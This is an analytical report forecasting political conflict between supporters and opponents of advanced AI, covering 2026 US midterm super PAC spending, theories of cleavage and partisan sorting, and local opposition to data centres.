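# Forecasting Political Conflict Between Supporters and Opponents of Advanced AI

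## What exactly is being forecast?

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as today's best, including systems that would surpass people at most tasks. Some people want companies to build it quickly and with few legal limits. Others want governments to slow, restrict or stop it. Both groups have organised and raised money, and in November 2026 they spent against each other in a US general election for the first time. The conflict might fade, become a lasting political division, or turn violent.

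The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted such a quarrel long before these organisations existed. *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) predicted that within two human generations scientists would know how to run brain-sized computers in brainlike ways, and that the main question in global politics would then be who or what is to be the dominant species. *The Artilect War* (2008) divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects far above the human level), Terrans, who oppose building them, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In its scenario, debate spreads from experts to the public, political parties form, and assassinations and sabotage follow. The Terrans then strike while they still can, the Cosmists strike back, and a war late in this century kills billions of people.

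De Garis's only evidence of how people would divide was informal votes at the end of talks, which usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are a poor sample of the public, and de Garis said most of them were ambivalent. Their votes are also weak evidence that they would join a political party, and even weaker evidence that they would join an army.

### Five outcomes

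De Garis treated party politics, violence and war as steps on one path. American history gives a reason to forecast them separately. The political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) recounts in *Once More Unto the Breach* that the Democratic Party of the late 1950s to early 1970s contained both the voters most opposed to further civil rights advances and those most in favour. During the Vietnam War it was the party of both antiwar protesters and the police and construction workers who beat them. The public was deeply divided and violence was more common than it is now, yet neither conflict set one party against the other. A forecaster who relied on a split between the parties to warn of violence would have missed the violence in both cases.

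A forecast of "political conflict over AI" therefore has to answer five separate questions. The first three are about the United States, where there is the most evidence, and the last two are about any country.

| Outcome | It has happened if | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Organised lobbying by both sides | Groups formed to influence AI policy spend at least $10 million on each side in a single federal election cycle | November 2028 |
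| Partisan sorting | Democrats and Republicans differ by at least 20 percentage points on the same question about slowing or restricting advanced AI, in national surveys by two different organisations within a year | End of 2028 |
| Durable cleavage | A social group, a shared identity and a party or mass organisation line up on the same side of the AI question through three presidential elections in a row | End of 2036 |
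| Scattered violence | Individuals or small groups carry out at least three attacks on people or property in one calendar year over the development of AI, with no organisation directing them | End of 2028 |
| Organised armed conflict | An armed organisation fights a government or a rival organisation over whether to develop AI, and at least 25 people die in a calendar year | End of 2036 |

These outcomes can occur together, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. There is a reason for each threshold, though other choices could also be reasonable.

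Lobbying here includes election spending, and both sides have already crossed the threshold once. Much of the money moves through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In *The AI Factions*, a field guide to the camps, Kate Gage (2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 midterms at $27.9 million on the accelerationist side and $44.4 million on the side that wants more regulation. We don't yet know whether both sides will spend again in 2028. Both promised to within days of the vote, but making that promise required nothing of them at the time.

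The 20-point threshold for sorting guards against noise. In a survey with 400 respondents from each party, chance alone can produce a gap of about seven points, and a slanted question can add more. Asking for results from two polling organisations reduces the risk that one oddly worded question determines the result.

An attack counts as scattered violence if the attacker, a court or the authorities link it to the dispute over AI. An accusation counts only provisionally, and the attack is removed from the count if the case collapses or another motive emerges. The threshold is deliberately low, at three attacks in a year, which is enough to distinguish a pattern from the actions of one disturbed person. A killing deserves a separate estimate because the count would not reflect its greater gravity.

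The 25-death minimum for armed conflict comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that catalogues wars. The fighting must be about whether to develop AI, so a war between two governments would not qualify just because data centres were targets. Peace through 2036 would settle only the part of the question that can be checked within a decade. It would not refute De Garis's prediction, which places the war in the second half of the century.

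### What makes a division a cleavage

Political scientists use the word cleavage for a division that lasts, unlike the many issues that fill the news for a year or two and then have no lasting effect on how people vote. The usual definition, from Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair (1990), has three elements: a social base, a shared identity or outlook, and organisation. *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, by Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues, adds to this definition that the groups must see each other as opponents and fight over policy.

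Class and religion are the standard cases, and *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (Lipset and Rokkan, 1967) is the classic account of them. In the case of class, industrial workers formed the social base, many saw themselves as working class with interests opposed to those of employers, and trade unions and labour parties organised them. In the case of religion, Catholics formed the base, the faith and its moral teaching gave them an outlook, and the church, its clubs and Catholic parties organised them. A voter might meet the same people at work, at the union hall and at the party meeting, which made it socially harder to switch sides.

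Members of such a bloc did not have to agree about much. Lipset and Rokkan observed that most large Western parties were conglomerates whose member groups differed on many questions but disliked their competitors more than each other. Similarly, people who fear that AI will cause human extinction and people who fear that it will raise their electricity bills could end up in the same bloc without agreeing on what the danger is.

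Shared circumstances alone are not enough to create a political side. Sociologists sort voters into categories such as "routine manual workers", but hardly anyone thinks of themselves as a routine manual worker. Bornschier and colleagues treat group identity as the missing link between a category and a political side. They also argue that voters switch parties more than they used to but seldom cross between ideological blocs. This is their response to some scholars who conclude, from the dramatic weakening of class and religious loyalties, that politics is now dominated by entrepreneurs who pick up an issue, win votes with it and move on.

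The distinction matters for reading news about AI. If the rival view is right, a candidate could win a race on AI in 2028 and the issue could be gone by 2032. If the cleavage view is right, the divide would still form slowly. Bornschier and colleagues study a newer European divide between universalist values and more traditional, nation-centred ones. It grew out of the social movements of the 1970s and 1980s, which fed Green and New Left parties, and then out of the far right's response to them. Ten years is therefore a short test, and a real cleavage over AI might be only partly formed by 2036.

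### Salience, sorting and two kinds of polarization

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters in the 2026 midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a high share for a new issue, but the question combined AI with data centres, and we can't tell from the answers which way those voters leaned or whether AI mattered more to them than prices or health care.

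Issue polarization is the movement of opinion towards opposed positions, leaving fewer people in the middle. Partisan sorting is the alignment of positions with party membership. Commentators use "polarization" for both, and Fiorina has objected to this for two decades. His essay *The Political Parties Have Sorted* illustrates the difference with small hypothetical electorates, and the same method works for AI. Suppose two parties have 100 voters each, and every voter prefers one of three policies: a ban on AI that surpasses people, licences for the companies that build it, or no limits.

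| | Party A | Party B | All 200 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 ban, 40 licences, 20 no limits | 20 ban, 40 licences, 40 no limits | 30% ban, 40% licences, 30% no limits |
| After sorting alone | 60 ban, 40 licences, 0 no limits | 0 ban, 40 licences, 60 no limits | 30% ban, 40% licences, 30% no limits |
| After polarization alone | 60 ban, 0 licences, 40 no limits | 40 ban, 0 licences, 60 no limits | 50% ban, 0% licences, 50% no limits |

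Sorting widens the gap between the parties on a ban from 20 points to 60, but national support for the ban stays at 30 percent and support for licences is unchanged. Polarization leaves nobody in the middle and raises national support for a ban to 50 percent, but the gap between the parties stays at 20 points. A pollster would therefore need to publish both the national figures and the party gap to show both kinds of change.

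Abortion in the United States came close to pure sorting. The General Social Survey has asked since 1972 whether abortion should be legal in each of six circumstances. Fiorina reports that the average number of yes answers stayed at about four for more than four decades. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed until the early 1990s and then moved steadily apart. The sorting is still incomplete, because about a quarter of Republicans say abortion should always be the woman's choice.

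Voters sort by changing their opinions to suit their party or changing party to suit their opinions. The electorate also sorts as older voters with mixed views die and younger voters with more consistent views replace them. Most of the evidence Fiorina reviews suggests that people more often change their opinions than their party, although abortion may be an exception. If AI follows the usual pattern, party gaps could open quickly even if most voters haven't thought much about AI.

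The table does not measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the other side as people. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded and do not want to socialise across party lines. The Polarization Research Lab, summarising research on sorting, notes that voters who agree on policy may still dislike each other out of something like team spirit. In the example above, 40 voters in each party want licences after sorting, but they could still dislike one another. A survey that asked only about policy would record them as the moderate centre.

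### Why "pro" and "anti" mislead

The labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" misdescribe many of the people involved. Safety advocates want governments to regulate, slow or pause AI development because of severe risks, but they may use AI every day. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes the typical safety advocate as generally pro-technology and fond of riding in driverless taxis. Justen works for a journalism centre whose funder also pays for much AI safety work, so this description comes from a friendly source, but it fits the movement's history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants AI development to stop, wrote around 1998 that reaching superhuman intelligence as fast as possible was the meaning of life for the time being.

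People who oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, may have no opinion on superhuman machines. When Gallup asked Americans in April 2026 why they opposed a data centre in their area, half of the opponents mentioned its use of resources (18 percent each named water and energy), and 16 percent mentioned pollution. The researcher Andy Masley reviewed the polling and also concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive the opposition more than fear of AI does, the technology site TechSpot reported in August 2026. Counting these people as part of a campaign against superintelligence would greatly overstate its size.

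Many people also hold both attitudes at once. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of public attitudes that includes views on EU rules, many respondents endorsed hopeful and fearful statements about AI together. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, likewise rejects the picture of two opposing sides in favour of a range of competing voices. Gage counts six factions in American politics:

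- Accelerationists, whom Gage calls the Tech Right, expect abundance from AI and argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China.
- Safety advocates believe advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the companies at the frontier.
- The AI ethics camp concentrates on harms that already exist, such as biased systems and the exploitation of data workers, and often regards talk of extinction as a distraction.
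- AI populists, mostly on the left, care less about what the technology can do than about who controls it and who gets rich from it.
- MAGA populists, from Donald Trump's political base, distrust the big technology companies and worry about jobs, children, and family and religious values.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of election campaigns.

These camps use the same words to mean different things. According to an edition of Gage's guide published in September 2026, "safety" means preventing extinction to safety advocates, preventing discrimination to the ethics camp and protecting children to MAGA populists, while accelerationists see it as a disguised attempt by big companies to write the rules for their rivals. The people who support "AI safety" in a poll therefore want quite different laws.

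Some views of AI have no camp behind them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, transformative in the way electricity was, rather than a new species. Their essay drew wide attention in 2025 and became a standard point of comparison for other writers. Yet Justen leaves this view off the list of tribes because nobody holds conferences, lobbies lawmakers or spends millions to advance it.

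## Who has organised for and against advanced AI?

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, did most of the organised spending on AI in the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. AI companies or their leaders have put money into both. Many groups with less money, from protest movements to trade unions, also want limits on AI, often for largely unrelated reasons.

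### Two networks, one industry

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million, according to election filings reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network's Think Big arm supports Democrats, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans.

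Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to current and potential allies in both parties. The threat of spending can matter more than the advertisements, because a lawmaker who fears the fund may drop a bill before any money is spent. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that state laws were the immediate target.

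Public First appeared a few months later to counter Leading the Future and copied its two-party design. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it goes to elections. The gift may still help campaigns indirectly, since paying for a group's other work leaves more of its remaining funds for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. In July 2026 the nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

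The dispute also divides individual companies, with employees and executives of the same firm funding opposing campaigns. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, lists an OpenAI researcher among the donors on the safety side, and reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Tech workers also support a third organisation, Guardrails Alliance, which has raised $11.7 million to campaign for AI safety.

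That makes totals for "the AI industry" hard to interpret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. The figure is a reasonable guide to how much AI wealth has entered politics, but not to the accelerationists' budget, because it includes Anthropic's gifts.

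Each side's actions have also drawn people to the other. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, had watched crypto money shape candidates' positions in 2024 and didn't want to see it again. Eliosoff told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising was the reason to start giving money on AI. Other safety donors told Curi that they cared less about party or particular policies than about industry money scaring candidates into silence.

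### Campaigners outside the super PACs

Some groups want much more than Public First does. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree by treaty to stop training the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can show that they are safe. It holds lawful protests and lobbies politicians. StopAI, from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices. Both groups are far smaller than the super PACs.

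The Future of Life Institute, an older safety organisation, has tried to build a broader coalition. Its Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The institute now runs campaigns under the label "pro-human", which it also used in its response to the midterms, *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). The label can include parents, workers and churchgoers who have never thought about human extinction from AI.

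Trade unions mostly object to what employers do with AI. The Writers Guild of America won limits on its use in scriptwriting after a strike in 2023, without having to take a position on superintelligence. Child-safety groups object to chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves or to form unhealthy attachments. These groups have cooperated when a single decision threatened all of them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws, after child-safety groups, unions, state officials of both parties and right-wing populists such as Bannon had campaigned against it. They agreed that states should keep the power to legislate, but did not need to agree on any particular law.

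Safety advocates also disagree with one another. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Advocates who want developers to stop would include Anthropic among them, while those who want a responsible developer in the lead could see Anthropic as an ally and welcome its money.

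They also disagree about tactics. According to Curi, Guardrails Alliance opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats complained to the group that this could elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

Accelerationists have a similar problem with their own allies. An essay in City Journal, a conservative magazine, argues for a new "pro-AI majority" but says the usual party lines will not produce one, because left and right are each divided over AI. The essay uses a survey by the polling firm Echelon Insights to put the natural pro-AI base at 30 percent of voters. It proposes to reach a majority by adding groups that like technology but are unsure about AI and offering them cheap tools for small businesses and workers, a very different strategy from frightening legislators.

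Organised activity in Europe has mostly been lobbying. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 members of parliament and peers by December 2025 to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. On the other side, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Union in July 2025 to postpone parts of its AI law for two years. The group extended well beyond AI developers such as Mistral to include companies that mainly use AI, such as Airbus.

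### What each side spent in 2026

Published spending totals for the midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they include different things. The largest, from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines crypto and AI. White's follow-up, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), attributes $170 million to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Sataua cites a similar figure, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, but it comes from White's own tracker and so isn't independent confirmation.

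The distinction between crypto and AI groups matters most for the defeats. White calculated the day after the election that these groups had put $74.7 million into the losing side of competitive races. Crypto groups had spent $64 million of that on the Ohio Senate race, trying to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown. So more than four-fifths of this spending went to one race and had nothing to do with AI policy.

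Other accounts use an even broader category. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, a left-wing opinion article published by In These Times, counts hundreds of millions of dollars from technology companies and their executives. Elon Musk spent an estimated $474 million supporting Republicans, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). Musk owns an AI developer, but he spent that money to keep Congress Republican, so we can't treat it as a campaign about AI.

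Gage's totals put the pro-regulation side well ahead in spending, contrary to the common picture of a rich industry facing outmatched critics. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) instead reports over $29 million from groups that promote AI and $21 million from sceptical ones. But it names only two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from sceptical groups, and Alex Bores is not one of them, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The count evidently omits that money, and adding it puts the pro-regulation side ahead. Curi's figure for safety groups and individual donors, $48 million by mid-October, also suggests that the pro-regulation side spent more.

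Both networks call themselves bipartisan, but their spending differed by party. By Rouhandeh's count, pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Sceptical groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. These figures cover only federal races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that both sides had spent in state elections as well.

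**The Bores primary.** The biggest battle of the cycle was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, a state legislator seeking the nomination, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Together, the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent between $21 million and $23 million on his candidacy, depending on the estimate. Sledge's lower figure, $21.3 million, is 42 percent of everything the networks spent in primaries.

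Bores lost, and Leading the Future had removed a prominent opponent. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the accelerationists did not gain a vote. Leading the Future's advertisements had focused on Bores's former job at the data company Palantir and on Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. They could persuade voters who had no opinion about AI, so the result does not show that Democratic voters were indifferent to it.

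After the primaries the networks largely kept out of close contests. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future, a fund designed to frighten politicians, was by then wary of being seen with them. It had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, with $34 million still in hand across its network. Stan reports that it eventually spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on corporate political money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems they never asked for.

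### Did voters punish pro-AI candidates?

Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive general election was in South Carolina. Its Republican arm and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", built a website around the nickname and won by 4.4 points. The other races with reported results fit much less well with the idea that voters turn on candidates because of AI money. The table uses the reports by Sataua and White, and includes primary spending where the candidate went on to a competitive general election.

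| Race | Accelerationist spending | Pro-regulation spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | | Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | | Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout, from Guardrails Alliance | Davis (Democrat) |
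| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts (Republican) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | | $960,000 for Marques (Republican), in the primary | Figures (Democrat) |
| Colorado, 8th District | | $600,000 against Evans (Republican) | Rutinel (Democrat) |

If we count each side's spending in each race as one bet, the candidate's party predicts eight of the nine results, while the spender's position on AI predicts six. All three bets that favoured a Democrat succeeded and five of the six that favoured a Republican failed, whereas the accelerationists won one of their four bets and the pro-regulation groups won three of their five. In Florida, the accelerationists beat Public First because they had favoured the Democrat. Seven races are far too few to measure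 an effect of AI, and Fairshake also spent $13.5 million against the opponent of Pete Ricketts, the one Republican winner.

The national result explains much of this. Democrats won both chambers and flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Republicans with many different kinds of donors lost.

South Carolina shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of attacks over data centres. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had Graham and Andrews level at 48 percent. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country then voted a little over four points more Democratic than the public evidence had suggested. A typical share of that national surprise would account for Andrews's entire margin of victory, but not for why such a Republican state was level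 in the first place. The attacks over data centres may have helped Andrews draw level, but so may anger about prices, the war with Iran or an appointed senator who had held the seat only since July.

A fairer test would compare Republicans who received accelerationist money with similar Republicans who didn't, measuring how far each group fell short of the forecasts. Counting wins can mislead in either direction. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favour AI and data-centre regulation, won all six of its races. In a year like this one, a committee could do that just by choosing Democrats in favourable seats.

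The content of the Democrats' advertising gives slightly better evidence that AI mattered. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about "tech accountability" in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found only two Democratic advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to continue with this message, but it reasonably argues that campaigns test messages before they pay to broadcast them. However, the advertisements were usually about the cost of living and political corruption, and used data centres and technology billionaires as examples, so a voter who responded to one had not necessarily formed a view on frontier AI.

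Voters' own accounts are similarly ambiguous. More than half told pollsters that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more people named corruption, living costs and the war. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, finds that AI did not decide most votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The present evidence better supports Hashim's reading. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, which is strong evidence about data centres, but none of those measures was about whether to build superintelligence.

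Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Before the vote, Leading the Future had set itself a different standard, which was to build a broad coalition. It told Curi that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that it had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. Backing candidates in safe seats fits that goal, because once elected they vote on bills like any other member. White is more critical of the practice, which crypto groups also follow, and says that giving modest sums to near-certain winners buys goodwill and produces an impressive success rate. Both explanations can be true. Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had little reason to say so, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

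What politicians believe about why a candidate lost may matter more than voters' actual reasons. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi in October that the cycle would test whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation lost, and whether people understood the money as a central reason. People can come to that understanding without much evidence. If members of Congress come to believe that Graham lost her seat because of accelerationist money, they will be slower to accept it in 2028, and fewer of them will fear Leading the Future's remaining $20 million.

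## Why did data centres become the main site of protest?

Americans expect AI to do the most harm to privacy, children's safety online and jobs, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's national survey from the summer of 2026, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Yet hundreds of protest groups have formed since early 2025 to oppose data centres.

Research on social movements uses three ideas to explain when people who share a worry start to act together: a concrete grievance, resources and networks, and political opportunity, meaning a realistic chance of influencing the authorities. Worry alone explains little because it is nearly always widespread. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that collective action depends more on whether discontented people have the money, time and organisations to act. Edward Walsh, who studied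 the towns around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant after its 1979 accident, added that a sudden and visible grievance can bring in people who have never protested before. In a 1973 study of American cities, Peter Eisinger found the most protest where local government was partly open to influence, since people who already get their way have no need to protest and people with no chance of success seldom try.

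Data centres fit all three ideas unusually well. They have a fixed location, make noise, and need land, water and a lot of electricity. E&E News describes a poll in which support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. But bills may not be the main complaint. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that in a November 2025 poll, quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support, though quality of life is a very broad category.

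Fighting a data centre also takes few resources. Neighbours often know each other, and they can copy methods that worked in other towns. Opponents are much more willing to act than supporters. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, a survey from May 2026, found that 40 percent of adults said they would consider signing a petition against a local data centre, while fewer than one in ten would act in support of one. Many of those people would never sign, but officials mostly hear from those who turn up.

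Local officials can also reject a data centre, because a developer usually needs permits or a zoning change from them. They make these decisions at public meetings, and residents can vote elected officials out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that residents angry about approvals in more than a dozen cities and towns had tried to recall the officials responsible rather than wait for the next election.

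A company can start training a new model without a public hearing or a county commissioner's approval, so opponents of training have no local decision to contest, as opponents of data centres do. The possible harms fall on everyone, so no town has a special reason to organise. Training needs data centres, but a company that loses a site in one county can train the same model in another.

### How large is the opposition?

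The most widely quoted counts of opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It sells reports on the political risks to data-centre projects, so it benefits when investors take those risks seriously. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states by early 2025. The count reached 396 at the end of that year and 833 by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By then there were groups in 49 states. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

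In the second quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The fall may not reflect weaker opposition, since Annenberg found that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their area rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer. Developers may instead have stopped proposing projects where they expected to lose.

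These counts are rough. Data Center Watch's free summary of the first quarter doesn't define an active group or give a rule for attributing a delay to protest rather than to financing or a power shortage. Researchers will also find more groups if they search harder. Most of the affected projects may still go ahead. In the first report, $18 billion of projects were blocked and $46 billion were only delayed. Researchers at Caltech, who counted only cancellations, found at least 88 since 2021.

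Local governments have meanwhile moved from refusing individual projects to restricting all of them. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres by August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Some did so without a proposed project to refuse. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring communities, and Independence County, Arkansas, which banned new projects through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

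State politicians in both parties have joined in. Legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and a statewide ban in Maine failed by one House vote. New York became the first state with a moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year pause (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*). The order stops environmental permits for new data centres that would use at least 50 megawatts while the state studies their effects, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. The legislature had passed its own bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new connections to the grid and ordered an audit.

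### A dispute in Utah

The Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, went from approval to retreat in little more than a month. Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, wanted to build a data centre there on 40,000 acres. The county approved it in early May 2026. Hundreds of people gathered to protest, complaining that officials had pushed the project through without proper consultation (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

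A small nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, then sued on behalf of five residents who made the same complaint. The group's 2024 revenue was about $200,000, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). The county had already approved the project, but state politicians also had influence over it. After the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns, O'Leary agreed to shrink Stratos to a quarter of its original size. The protesters had won a large concession, but the project would still cover 10,000 acres if the reduction applies to its land.

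### Do foreign accounts drive the opposition?

During the dispute O'Leary claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were working for the Chinese government, later admitted to having none, and now faces a defamation lawsuit. But the suspicion is common among investors and Republican politicians. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money", and in June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026).

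There is good evidence that foreign accounts post about data centres. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, who posed as Americans to post comments and cartoons about rising power costs. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that in August the social network X identified 200 accounts posting about AI and energy within a suspected Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts. The threat-intelligence firm Alethea found Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media amplifying the opposition.

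The evidence that these posts had any effect is much weaker. OpenAI's head of threat investigations saw no sign that the operation had succeeded, and OpenAI, which needs data centres, had no obvious reason to understate its effect. Alethea told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure impact. Richards adds that most of Alethea's examples were translations or reposts of accurate American journalism, which Americans could already read.

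Claims about money are better supported in a few places. Catenacci (2026) reports in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* that a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a Marxist-Leninist group with links to China, helped a local coalition block a project near Atlanta. Masley (2026) accepts in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that fringe groups with funding from a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party have blocked data centres in one or two places. But a socialist group can oppose a data centre without instructions from Beijing, and one or two blocked projects are a tiny share of the national total.

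Secret payments could still come to light, but they would have to account for a large change in public opinion. Masley notes that voters were evenly split over a local data centre in August 2025, and that three-quarters were opposed a year later.

### Opposition to AI, or to a neighbour?

Growing fear of AI does not seem to be driving the protests. Annenberg found that opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI are also much less pessimistic about it than people who never use it, yet the two groups oppose a local data centre at similar rates, 60 and 64 percent.

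Opponents of data centres cite the centres' effects more often than AI itself. Their main complaint is resource use, and about one in five told Gallup that they were concerned about local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land. Only 14 percent gave negative views of AI as a reason, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

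*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres and grouped the arguments against the centres. Resource use made up 43 percent of these arguments, and secrecy and disputed siting decisions 34 percent. The rest concerned politics and corporate accountability. The study also found 2.6 posts against data centres for every one in favour, but that ratio is less reliable because it counted as opposition any post that expressed concern about water or power or reported a rejected project.

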